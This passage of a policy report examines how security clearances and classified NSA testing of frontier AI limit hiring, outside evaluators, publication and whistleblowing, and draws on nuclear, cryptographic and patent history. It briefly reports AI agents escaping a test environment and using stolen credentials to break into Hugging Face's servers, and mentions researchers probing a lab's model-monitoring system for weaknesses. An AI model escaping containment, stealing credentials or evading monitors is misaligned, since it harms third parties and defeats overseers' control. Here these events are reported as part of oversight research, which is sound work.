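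A rough calculation shows the cost of the wait. Suppose a body has 40 technical posts and people stay for three years on average, so it fills about 13 posts a year. If every new hire waits 146 days for a Top Secret clearance, the recent government-wide average for the fastest 90 percent, then

13.3 × 146 ÷ 365 ≈ 5.3 posts

are empty at any time. If only ten of the 40 posts need the clearance, the figure falls to about 1.3. These numbers assume that nobody arrives with a clearance or starts on interim access, so they are on the high side. They also leave out the applicants who would never have qualified.

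If only a small group is cleared, most of the team can start quickly, work with universities and companies, and build the testing software in the open. The cleared members read the intelligence and suggest what to test. But the body then depends on very few people. If CAISI had two cleared hacking specialists and one left for a lab, the other would have to check every classified scenario alone. Uncleared colleagues also couldn't tell whether a strange request from the cleared group reflected real intelligence or a misunderstanding of how the model works.

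In the US, a mix of classified and open teams is probably the better design for CAISI, since the NSA already does the fully classified work. But CAISI gains less from this design than the British institute does, because the citizenship rule also applies to CAISI's open team. Foreign guest researchers could make up some of the difference, provided NIST does not reinstate the three-year limit.

CAISI could also fill its cleared posts the way Britain does, by hiring specialists on condition that they later pass vetting and having them work on unclassified tests in the meantime. These hires would be of limited use for the first few months, but the approach would let CAISI recruit from the AI companies, where most of the expertise is.

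## How clearances limit outside experts and public criticism

Most AI safety researchers don't work for a government testing body or a lab with cleared staff, so they lose access to the evidence when the government moves a test into a classified setting. The few who get a clearance can see the evidence but are less free to discuss it.

### Outside evaluators and the classified tests

An independent evaluator who wants to check the NSA's hacking benchmark has no right to see it. Senator Budd's office noted that the June 2026 order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments.

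The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials first, but they also all work for the government. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, complained that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

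The evaluators have said less. METR's publications list, *Updates*, shows nothing specifically about the classified tests between June and early November. Neither METR nor Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that studies deception by AI models, appears to have announced that any of its staff hold security clearances.

In a November 2025 job notice, *US/NatSec Specialist*, Apollo Research sought someone who had previously held at least a Secret clearance. The job is to brief officials and build relationships, not to test models. A past clearance would help with that, but it would not let the person read a classified result unless an agency or a cleared company sponsored them again. It is unclear whether Apollo filled the post.

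The lab employee who holds a clearance may not be the one who understands the test. In *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, a posting for a job in Washington, OpenAI seeks someone with a Top Secret clearance and access to intelligence compartments, but says technical leads elsewhere in the company "will often own" the design and interpretation of the evaluations.

Officials might also hesitate to sponsor evaluators they don't trust. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics point to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. They also note that a lead investigator of an OpenAI security incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replies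 that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The concern about independence is fair, but classified testing does not solve it, because it replaces evaluators who may be too close to the companies with officials whom outsiders cannot check.

Security is another argument for keeping the tests away from small organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes sorting information into six levels and limiting the most sensitive, such as facts about unreleased models, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. These precautions are sensible for company secrets, but a foreign intelligence service would try much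 harder to get the NSA's hacking tests than an ordinary criminal would to get an access key.

Journalists lose access differently because they depend on people willing to talk. Most of what the public knows about the unpublished framework came from people whom officials had briefed. Someone who describes an unclassified briefing risks being left out of the next one, but describing a classified test result risks prison. In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson while investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents. The government did not accuse Natanson of a crime, but agents took her phone and computers, which could identify other sources.

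### What outsiders can still see

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because most evidence about frontier models comes from the companies. Outside experts have tested AI systems and spoken publicly about their risks without needing clearances. Since June 2026, METR has published summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its president has testified to the Senate about dangerous behaviour by AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own models, and published an account of the new weaknesses they found.

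In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. A METR researcher without a clearance may therefore be able to see a great deal of Anthropic's information about a model but not the government's test results for that model.

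Company secrecy can also hide a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

However, METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers of its study know roughly how much they are missing. A cleared evaluator would have no such right, and an agency could classify even the existence of a particular test, so readers of an NSA summary may not know how much was left out.

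Evaluators can also hold back without anyone ordering them to. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator should leave out weak claims anyway. But METR has $71 million in recent funding commitments, none of it from frontier labs. If it is this careful with companies that control its access, a small evaluator would probably be at least as careful with an agency that controls its clearances.

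### What a cleared researcher signs

Before seeing anything classified, a person signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government that normally lasts for life. The signer promises not to disclose classified information without authorisation, whether or not it is marked, and to check with an official when unsure whether information is classified. Any money earned from an unauthorised disclosure goes to the government.

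People admitted to intelligence compartments sign a stricter agreement, Form 4414, which adds prepublication review. They must submit any writing, including fiction, that contains or describes compartmented information, or that they have reason to believe is derived from it. They may not show the text to anyone without clearance, including a publisher or co-author, until the agency approves it. Form 312 by itself does not impose this duty, although the NSA, the CIA and some other agencies have broader rules for their staff and contractors.

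Under the Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence. Another law with the same maximum covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, the NSA's main work. Taking classified documents home can bring up to five years. Publishing a text without the required review is not normally a crime if it contains no secrets, but the author can lose the clearance and all the profits.

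Suppose a safety researcher at a lab has read the NSA's report on her company's model and signed both forms. The table shows roughly what she would have to do before publishing different kinds of material.

| What she wants to publish | What she has to do |
|---|---|
| A paper on detecting deception in a public model, unrelated to her classified work | Usually nothing beyond her company's own approval |
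| An article criticising the June order, based on public sources | Nothing if it stays away from what she read; submit it if it comes close |
| A claim that the NSA's benchmark contains errors | Submit it, and expect reviewers to remove the details |
| A comment on whether a leaked test result is genuine | She can't confirm or deny it, because a leak does not declassify anything |
| Unclassified results from a Pentagon contract | Ask the contracting officer, normally at least ten working days ahead |

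A researcher with a clearance can still publish most ordinary safety research. Publishing is hardest when her work is close to classified material she has read. If she writes about router vulnerabilities in general after learning about a secret one, she may not be sure where an idea came from. The safest choice is to submit everything on the subject for prepublication review or to write about something else. Her uncleared co-authors would have to wait for the review too.

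### Prepublication review in the courts

The leading case is Snepp v. United States (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, without hearing oral argument. It ordered him to give all his profits from the book to the government and to submit future writing for review. The majority reasoned that an agency must be able to check the text because an author can't always tell which details would help a foreign intelligence service.

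In Edgar v. Haines, Timothy Edgar, who had worked on civil liberties in the intelligence agencies, and four other former officials brought a broader challenge. They argued that the review rules of the CIA, the NSA, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were too vague and covered too much, and that reviewers were slow and treated friendly authors better than critics. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that the five had a right to sue but upheld the rules as reasonable, relying on Snepp. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

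Under Form 4414, the government promises an answer within 30 working days. Short articles often come back sooner, but books can take far longer. Melvin Goodman, one of the five plaintiffs, waited 11 months for the CIA to finish reviewing a book about his time there. Mark Fallon, another plaintiff, waited more than seven months for a book criticising the torture of prisoners, and reviewers demanded 113 cuts. Both books were controversial and both writers later sued, so their reviews were probably slower than average. As demand grew, the CIA's board went from reviewing a few dozen submissions a year in the 1970s to roughly 8,400 a year by the mid-2010s.

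Such delays matter more for AI than for history or memoir. At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 30 percent during a six-week review and about eightfold in 11 months. A warning about a particular model would usually still be useful after six weeks, but after 11 months the company would probably have replaced the model.

Critics of prepublication review usually understate its benefits. It lets an author fix an accidental disclosure before it does harm, and approval gives the author some protection against prosecution. Its main weakness is that the agency being criticized often decides what its critic may publish. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but an author who disputes a cut must first appeal within the agency. A lawsuit can then take years, and judges tend to defer to the government on what is secret.

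### Losing a clearance as a punishment

Prepublication review applies to particular texts, but revoking a clearance can punish a person for anything, including public statements that contained no secrets. Someone whose job requires a clearance also loses the job.

On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had led CISA during the 2020 election. Trump had fired him at the time for saying publicly that the election was secure. The order called Krebs a "bad-faith actor" who had abused his office, and accused him of suppressing conservative views but not of leaking anything. It also repeated the false claim that the election was rigged.

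The order also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he was then an executive. Those colleagues had no part in what Trump objected to. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the government's investigation of him. No court appears to have ruled on the order.

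An AI company would probably be under more pressure than SentinelOne was. If only three people at a lab can see classified test results, suspending their clearances cuts the lab off from those results. This gives an executive a reason to ask a colleague not to criticise the government, even if the colleague has no clearance to lose.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them as a group of politicising intelligence, leaking it or breaking professional standards, but did not publish evidence against each person. The list included Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist and one of the government's senior experts on AI. There is no public evidence that his views on AI were a reason for the decision, but the NSA, which tests frontier models, lost a specialist who would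 be hard to replace.

Courts have been more willing to intervene when the government gives no individual reason. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance in March 2025 under a presidential memorandum that named him along with 14 political figures and other critics. The only stated reason was that their access was no longer in the national interest. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the revocation, finding that the government had probably punished Zaid for representing clients it disliked. Ali's ruling still allowed the government to revoke the clearance through the normal individual process. Judges also struck down orders that targeted four law firms, in part by suspending their lawyers' clearances. The government appealed in all these cases.

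These rulings help people whom the president singles out in public, but they do much less for a researcher whose agency opens an ordinary review a few weeks after she publishes a critical article. The Egan decision still keeps judges from second-guessing whether she deserves a clearance, and she would need strong evidence that the official reason was false.

It is hard to measure how many people keep quiet for fear of losing a clearance. After the order against Krebs, Reuters asked 33 large companies with cybersecurity businesses and three industry groups for comment, and only one industry group commented. The silence may reflect that fear, though companies often refuse to comment on politics. Dozens of security experts later signed an open letter defending him, which was organised by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A professor or independent consultant can sign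 such a letter more easily than a company with government customers can.

The government's defenders point out that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the president must be able to remove people he doesn't trust without first proving misconduct. This is the normal rule in individual cases, for good reasons, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to suspend the clearances of Krebs's colleagues.

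### How to report a danger lawfully

A cleared person who finds a serious problem is not allowed to give classified details to the press, but may report the problem through official channels. Form 312 states that it does not override the laws on reporting to Congress or to inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies.

The main route for whistleblowers in intelligence work is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which covers contractors as well as government employees. A whistleblower takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency head has seven more days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If not, the whistleblower may still go to the committees, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for handling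 classified information.

A whistleblower complaint can take much longer than three weeks to reach Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a complaint against Gabbard, filed the previous May, had taken more than eight months to reach congressional leaders. Her office denied blocking it and argued that the deadline did not apply because the inspector general had not found the complaint credible. The whistleblower's lawyer replied that the office had failed to provide the instructions the whistleblower needed to go to Congress directly.

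A more basic problem for company staff is that the 1998 law defines an urgent concern as a serious problem with an "intelligence activity" and excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If NSA officials hid a test result, that would probably count. But if the NSA told a lab that its model was dangerous and the lab released it anyway, the wrongdoing would be the lab's, and an inspector general could reasonably decide that the law didn't cover it.

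Another law protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if their employer is a Pentagon contractor, subcontractor or grant holder. Joining the voluntary framework does not make a lab any of these. The law also excludes work for the intelligence agencies. A cleared safety researcher might therefore be able to report a danger without breaking secrecy law but have little protection if the company then fired her. She also could not safely explain the details to a lawyer without a clearance. This need for cleared lawyers is one reason the case of Zaid, who represents such people, matters beyond his own career.

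Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect staff at AI companies who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a nondisclosure agreement could not waive these rights. The bill does not appear to have passed.

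California already has a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Neither the federal bill nor the California law would let a researcher give classified information to someone without a clearance, and the state attorney general's office may have no one who can lawfully read it.

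### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

AI companies can restrict what their staff say without relying on secrecy law. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 raised the same problem.

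In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

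News of the dismissals came out on 1 October. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, they replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and made the letter public. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied working with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow and denied leaking to The Information, which had reported security concerns about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

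The three give different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

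OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers for their views. It said it fired them over a "breach of trust" and wrote, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three and did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

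Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The letter concedes that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation "in real time". That makes it quite possible that Korbak made an honest mistake, and makes OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear less convincing. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, its failure to explain them leaves other employees guessing about what they may tell an evaluator. Korbak and co-authors wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak, but gave no count or survey.

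They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI continued to work with outsiders, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators access similar to an employee's.

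If the Hugging Face investigation had been classified, the three could not have responded as they did. Within about a week of losing their jobs, they published a letter that named the projects they had worked on and described the emails. The worst OpenAI could do in response was probably to sue them. Cleared researchers would have had to submit any passage close to the secrets for review, and might have gone to prison if they misjudged what was secret. However, a contractor normally gets written reasons and a hearing when DCSA intends to revoke a clearance, whereas Korbak wrote that he got a meeting and then a security guard took his badge.

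### Cleared critics and the record of JASON

Some experts argue that outsiders should accept these restrictions because a critic who has read the evidence is harder to dismiss. For example, a professor without a clearance who calls the NSA's benchmark badly designed can only guess at what is in it, but one with a clearance can privately tell the people who could fix it which test is faulty.

The best evidence for this view comes from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. Members have clearances, keep their university jobs and spend part of each summer on studies that agencies request. JASON chooses its own members and publishes many of its unclassified reports.

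JASON's most successful study was probably its 1995 one on nuclear testing. Some officials wanted any test ban to allow very small explosions, to check that old weapons still worked. JASON members, led by the physicist Sidney Drell and working with weapons designers, used classified data to conclude that the United States did not need such tests to stay confident in its weapons. The government released an unclassified summary, and the same month President Bill Clinton endorsed a ban on all nuclear tests, however small. JASON was only one of Clinton's sources of advice, which also included the weapons laboratories, but no group without access to weapons data could have made the technical case as convincingly.

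Other studies had less effect on public debate. In 1967 four scientists working with JASON concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would be a serious mistake for the United States. The public did not see their report until 2003, and there is no good evidence that it changed a decision. JASON's proposal for a barrier of electronic sensors against North Vietnamese supply routes reached decision-makers, but the Pentagon combined it with heavy bombing that some JASON members came to regret.

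Cleared scientists have also criticised the government in public. In 1968 Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing JASON member, and Hans Bethe, another government adviser, used only unclassified information to explain in Scientific American why cheap decoys could defeat the planned missile defence system. Two years later Garwin testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that President Richard Nixon supported, although Garwin had advised the White House on it. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Garwin had served. Historians count anger at such testimony among the reasons.

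JASON has lost a Pentagon sponsor twice. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its funding after the group refused to accept members chosen by the agency, and another Pentagon office took over. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying it no longer needed as many studies, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme became the sponsor. JASON survived both times because it had more than one customer. An AI evaluator that depended on the NSA for its clearances and test data might be unable to replace the NSA if it withdrew its support.

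Clearances do not guarantee good judgement about AI either. An unclassified 2017 JASON study for the Pentagon rightly warned that neural networks were unreliable, but it treated human-level general AI as a small field that got more attention than its results deserved. Few experts did much better at the time, and classified information would hardly have helped.

JASON's record supports giving some outsiders clearances, especially where the technical answer depends on secret data and the sponsor agrees in advance to publish a summary. It is weaker evidence that clearances would make critics of frontier AI more effective, because JASON's members have unusual job security. A tenured physicist who loses a contract still has a salary and a laboratory, but a safety researcher at an AI lab who loses a clearance may lose the work that gave her relevant expertise.

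## Evidence from nuclear, cryptographic and other secret research

JASON has only a few dozen members, so its record is weak evidence of how security rules affect a whole scientific workforce. Better evidence comes from nuclear weapons and cryptography, where governments have restricted research for decades, and from statistical studies of secrecy orders and of scientists who came under suspicion. No study seems to have isolated the effect of clearances, so all of these are partial comparisons.

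### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb relied on people whom its security officers distrusted. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing two refugee physicists, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, on secret work. Two years later General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused to sign it. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Groves kept both men on the project and had them watched, Szilard by Army agents who followed him and Fermi by a bodyguard.

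Other foreigners joined the Manhattan Project through the British government, which sent a group of scientists under an agreement of August 1943. About two dozen of them went to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Several of the group were refugees. Otto Frisch, an Austrian, quickly became a British citizen so he could go. Joseph Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves made an exception for him. Earlier in the war, British rules had kept Frisch out of secret radar research, which left him free to work out with Rudolf Peierls how little uranium a bomb would need.

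Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its own people. But Britain had not adequately vetted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who became British in 1942 and had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941. Britain's security service had a report that he was a Communist but discounted it, partly because it came from the Nazi government. At Los Alamos, Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

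The Fuchs case is a strong argument for checking foreign scientists carefully and not relying on an ally's word, but a weaker one for a citizenship rule. At least three other Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, were born in New York. A rule admitting only US citizens would have let those three in while excluding Fermi as well as Fuchs.

Need-to-know rules also caused problems in the Manhattan Project. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Staff there did not know enough nuclear physics to fix their production problems, or to see that they risked a serious accident, until Feynman and others persuaded the authorities to explain it to them. This is one participant's recollection, and Donovan, a former White House official for research security, uses it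 to argue against excessive secrecy. But it is a real example of the problem an AI lab would face if only a few cleared employees could read the test results.

### Oppenheimer and Qian

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, suspended the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the American-born physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The charges covered his past Communist associations, lies he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed in June 1954, one day before his consulting contract expired. In 2022 the Energy Secretary vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

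The Oppenheimer case is good evidence that officials can use a clearance to get rid of an adviser whose views they dislike, as Trump's order against Chris Krebs also suggests. But Oppenheimer really had lied to security officers, so the case isn't a pure example. It is much weaker evidence of a loss of talent. He kept his job running a research institute in Princeton, and although scientists at Los Alamos protested, the laboratories kept designing new weapons rapidly. There seems to be no count of people who resigned over the case or who later declined to advise the government.

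Qian Xuesen is the usual example of an expert whom security rules drove away. Qian, a Chinese citizen who co-founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had a clearance during the Second World War. The US government withdrew it in 1950 over an allegation, which he denied, that he had belonged to the Communist Party. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for two weeks and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and later led China's missile programme.

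Donovan blames Qian's expulsion for "the strategic situation we find ourselves in today". That is a lot to attribute to one man, since China also had Soviet missiles and advisers in the late 1950s, as well as other scientists who had returned from abroad. It is also unclear whether Qian would have stayed in America if he had kept his clearance, because he had applied for citizenship but had an elderly father in China. The case does show that experts keep their knowledge when they lose their clearance, so a government that dismisses one needs to consider who will hire them next.

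### The weapons laboratories after the Wen Ho Lee case

The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen, provides more evidence on recruitment. Los Alamos fired him in 1999, after the FBI had suspected him of giving China nuclear weapons secrets. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reports that he spent nine months in solitary confinement, although the government never charged him with espionage and eventually dropped all but one of 59 charges of mishandling data. Lee admitted improperly downloading classified files. A Justice Department report called the FBI's investigation deeply flawed but rejected the claim that the FBI had singled him out because of his race.

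Asian American staff were worried from the start. In the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs’ Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*, an engineer at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, described "a lot of fear and concern" that managers did not know about. In early 2000, two academic associations urged Asian American scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories.

Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cites a New York Times report that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying for jobs at Los Alamos or accepting them. Reportedly, no Chinese graduate students applied for the laboratory's top postdoctoral fellowships in February 2000, although about half of the ten finalists had previously been ethnic Chinese. Richard Mah, a manager at Los Alamos, told the Times that the boycott had greatly affected hiring.

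There is less evidence that existing staff left. GAO found that the minority share of staff at the three weapons laboratories rose between 1995 and 2000, though not for every group at every laboratory. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that the share at Lawrence Livermore rose from 18 to 19 percent, with a slight increase for Asian Americans.

Applications can collapse while the composition of the workforce stays stable, because a workforce changes slowly. Suppose Asian Americans make up 10 percent of a laboratory's staff and the laboratory replaces 5 percent of its staff each year. If it hired no Asian Americans for a year, and people of every group left at the same rate, their share would fall only to 9.5 percent. GAO's figures on staff composition also stop in 2000, so they could leave out most of the effect.

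Other things besides the Lee case were also putting people off. Technology companies were offering stock options at the height of the internet boom, while the Energy Department was introducing polygraphs and travel restrictions. *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the department applied many of its new measures to all its laboratories, including unclassified ones with very different security needs, and that morale suffered most at the weapons laboratories.

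Los Alamos could not easily replace the people it was losing. In *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy, 1999), a group of the laboratory's senior scientists reported that 24 people had applied for one postdoctoral post, none of them a US citizen. They warned that the laboratory would lose its scientific vitality without strong ties to universities.

Hiring foreign researchers has also harmed security. In U.S. *Senate Hearing 119-45*, a senator said that China had lured back former Energy Department researchers who were now helping it develop hypersonic missiles and advanced submarines. If so, the harm came partly from skills the researchers had learned legally and taken home, and protecting documents would not have prevented it.

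### Cryptography outside the NSA

Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign partners did most of the advanced research on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later, three researchers at MIT published RSA, a practical method of encrypting messages with a key that anyone may know.

The US government tried to slow public research on cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society IEEE, warning that publishing such research might violate the arms-export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two of his students' papers at a conference that autumn because the university's lawyer thought a tenured professor could better withstand a court case. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin,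 but withdrew the order within months after protests. From the early 1980s, many researchers voluntarily sent papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency seldom asked for changes.

Secret agencies had got there first with several of the best-known ideas.

| Idea | Discovered in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
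| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers | IBM, 1974, kept secret at the NSA's request | 1990 | 16 years |

Classified research was evidently of high quality. The inventors at GCHQ solved the mathematical problem behind public-key encryption, but they did not find most of the uses for the method. GCHQ made little use of it and did not reveal the discovery until 1997, by which time the published version was already protecting online payments.

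Outsiders also found mistakes. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a classified NSA algorithm while giving the government a way to recover the key. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the key-recovery feature. He did not need to see the algorithm. The government had let five outside experts examine the algorithm, and they found no serious weakness. Their verdict held up after the NSA declassified the algorithm in 1998 and academics attacked it.

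When NIST needed a new encryption standard, it ran an open international competition. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won in 2000, and three years later the NSA approved their cipher for protecting Top Secret information. Neither could ordinarily have obtained a US clearance, because they were not US citizens.

Public cryptography also did some of the harm that the NSA had feared. Foreign governments and criminals got strong encryption, and the agency presumably lost access to communications it could once have read. Outsiders can't measure that loss because the record of what the NSA can read is secret.

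### Secret patents in the Second World War

Davida's secrecy order was a late use of a power that the US government had exercised on a large scale in the 1940s. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 wartime patent applications that the Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret, about one in 25 of those filed. They covered subjects including radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. The government cancelled most of the orders on 30 November 1945. This created something close to a natural experiment, because an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and a similar one from 1945 for only a few months.

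Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies that had received secrecy orders at a high rate were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mainly from small companies and those without a government research contract.

He then compared later patents' citations of secret inventions with their citations of other inventions from the same field and year. For companies without a research contract, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Government contractors' inventions showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secrets with military suppliers. The gap was largest among patents filed three to four years after the original invention and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed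 follow-up work without ending it.

The secrecy orders probably protected the technology. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped only in 1945, when the government lifted the orders.

The main uncertainty is whether companies stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because small companies changed more than large ones, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. He also studied restrictions on inventions, and restrictions on people may not work the same way. Secrecy orders are much rarer now. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

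### Scientists of Chinese descent after 2016

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that also pursued academics for failing to disclose ties to China. It ended the programme in 2022. The scientists in the following studies mostly did open research, so the studies are mainly evidence of how a security campaign affects people whom no rule bars from their work.

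Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad in *Caught in the crossfire*. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the study, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, reports 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over the period, and by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

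Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

These numbers probably overstate the initiative's effect. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022, preprint) acknowledges that its volunteers may have been unusually worried and that both known biases in the survey would exaggerate the results. Respondents who considered leaving also may not have left. The migration data have no comparison group, and returns to China were already rising steadily before 2018 as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. Some people counted as departures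 may have been students who had always planned to go home.

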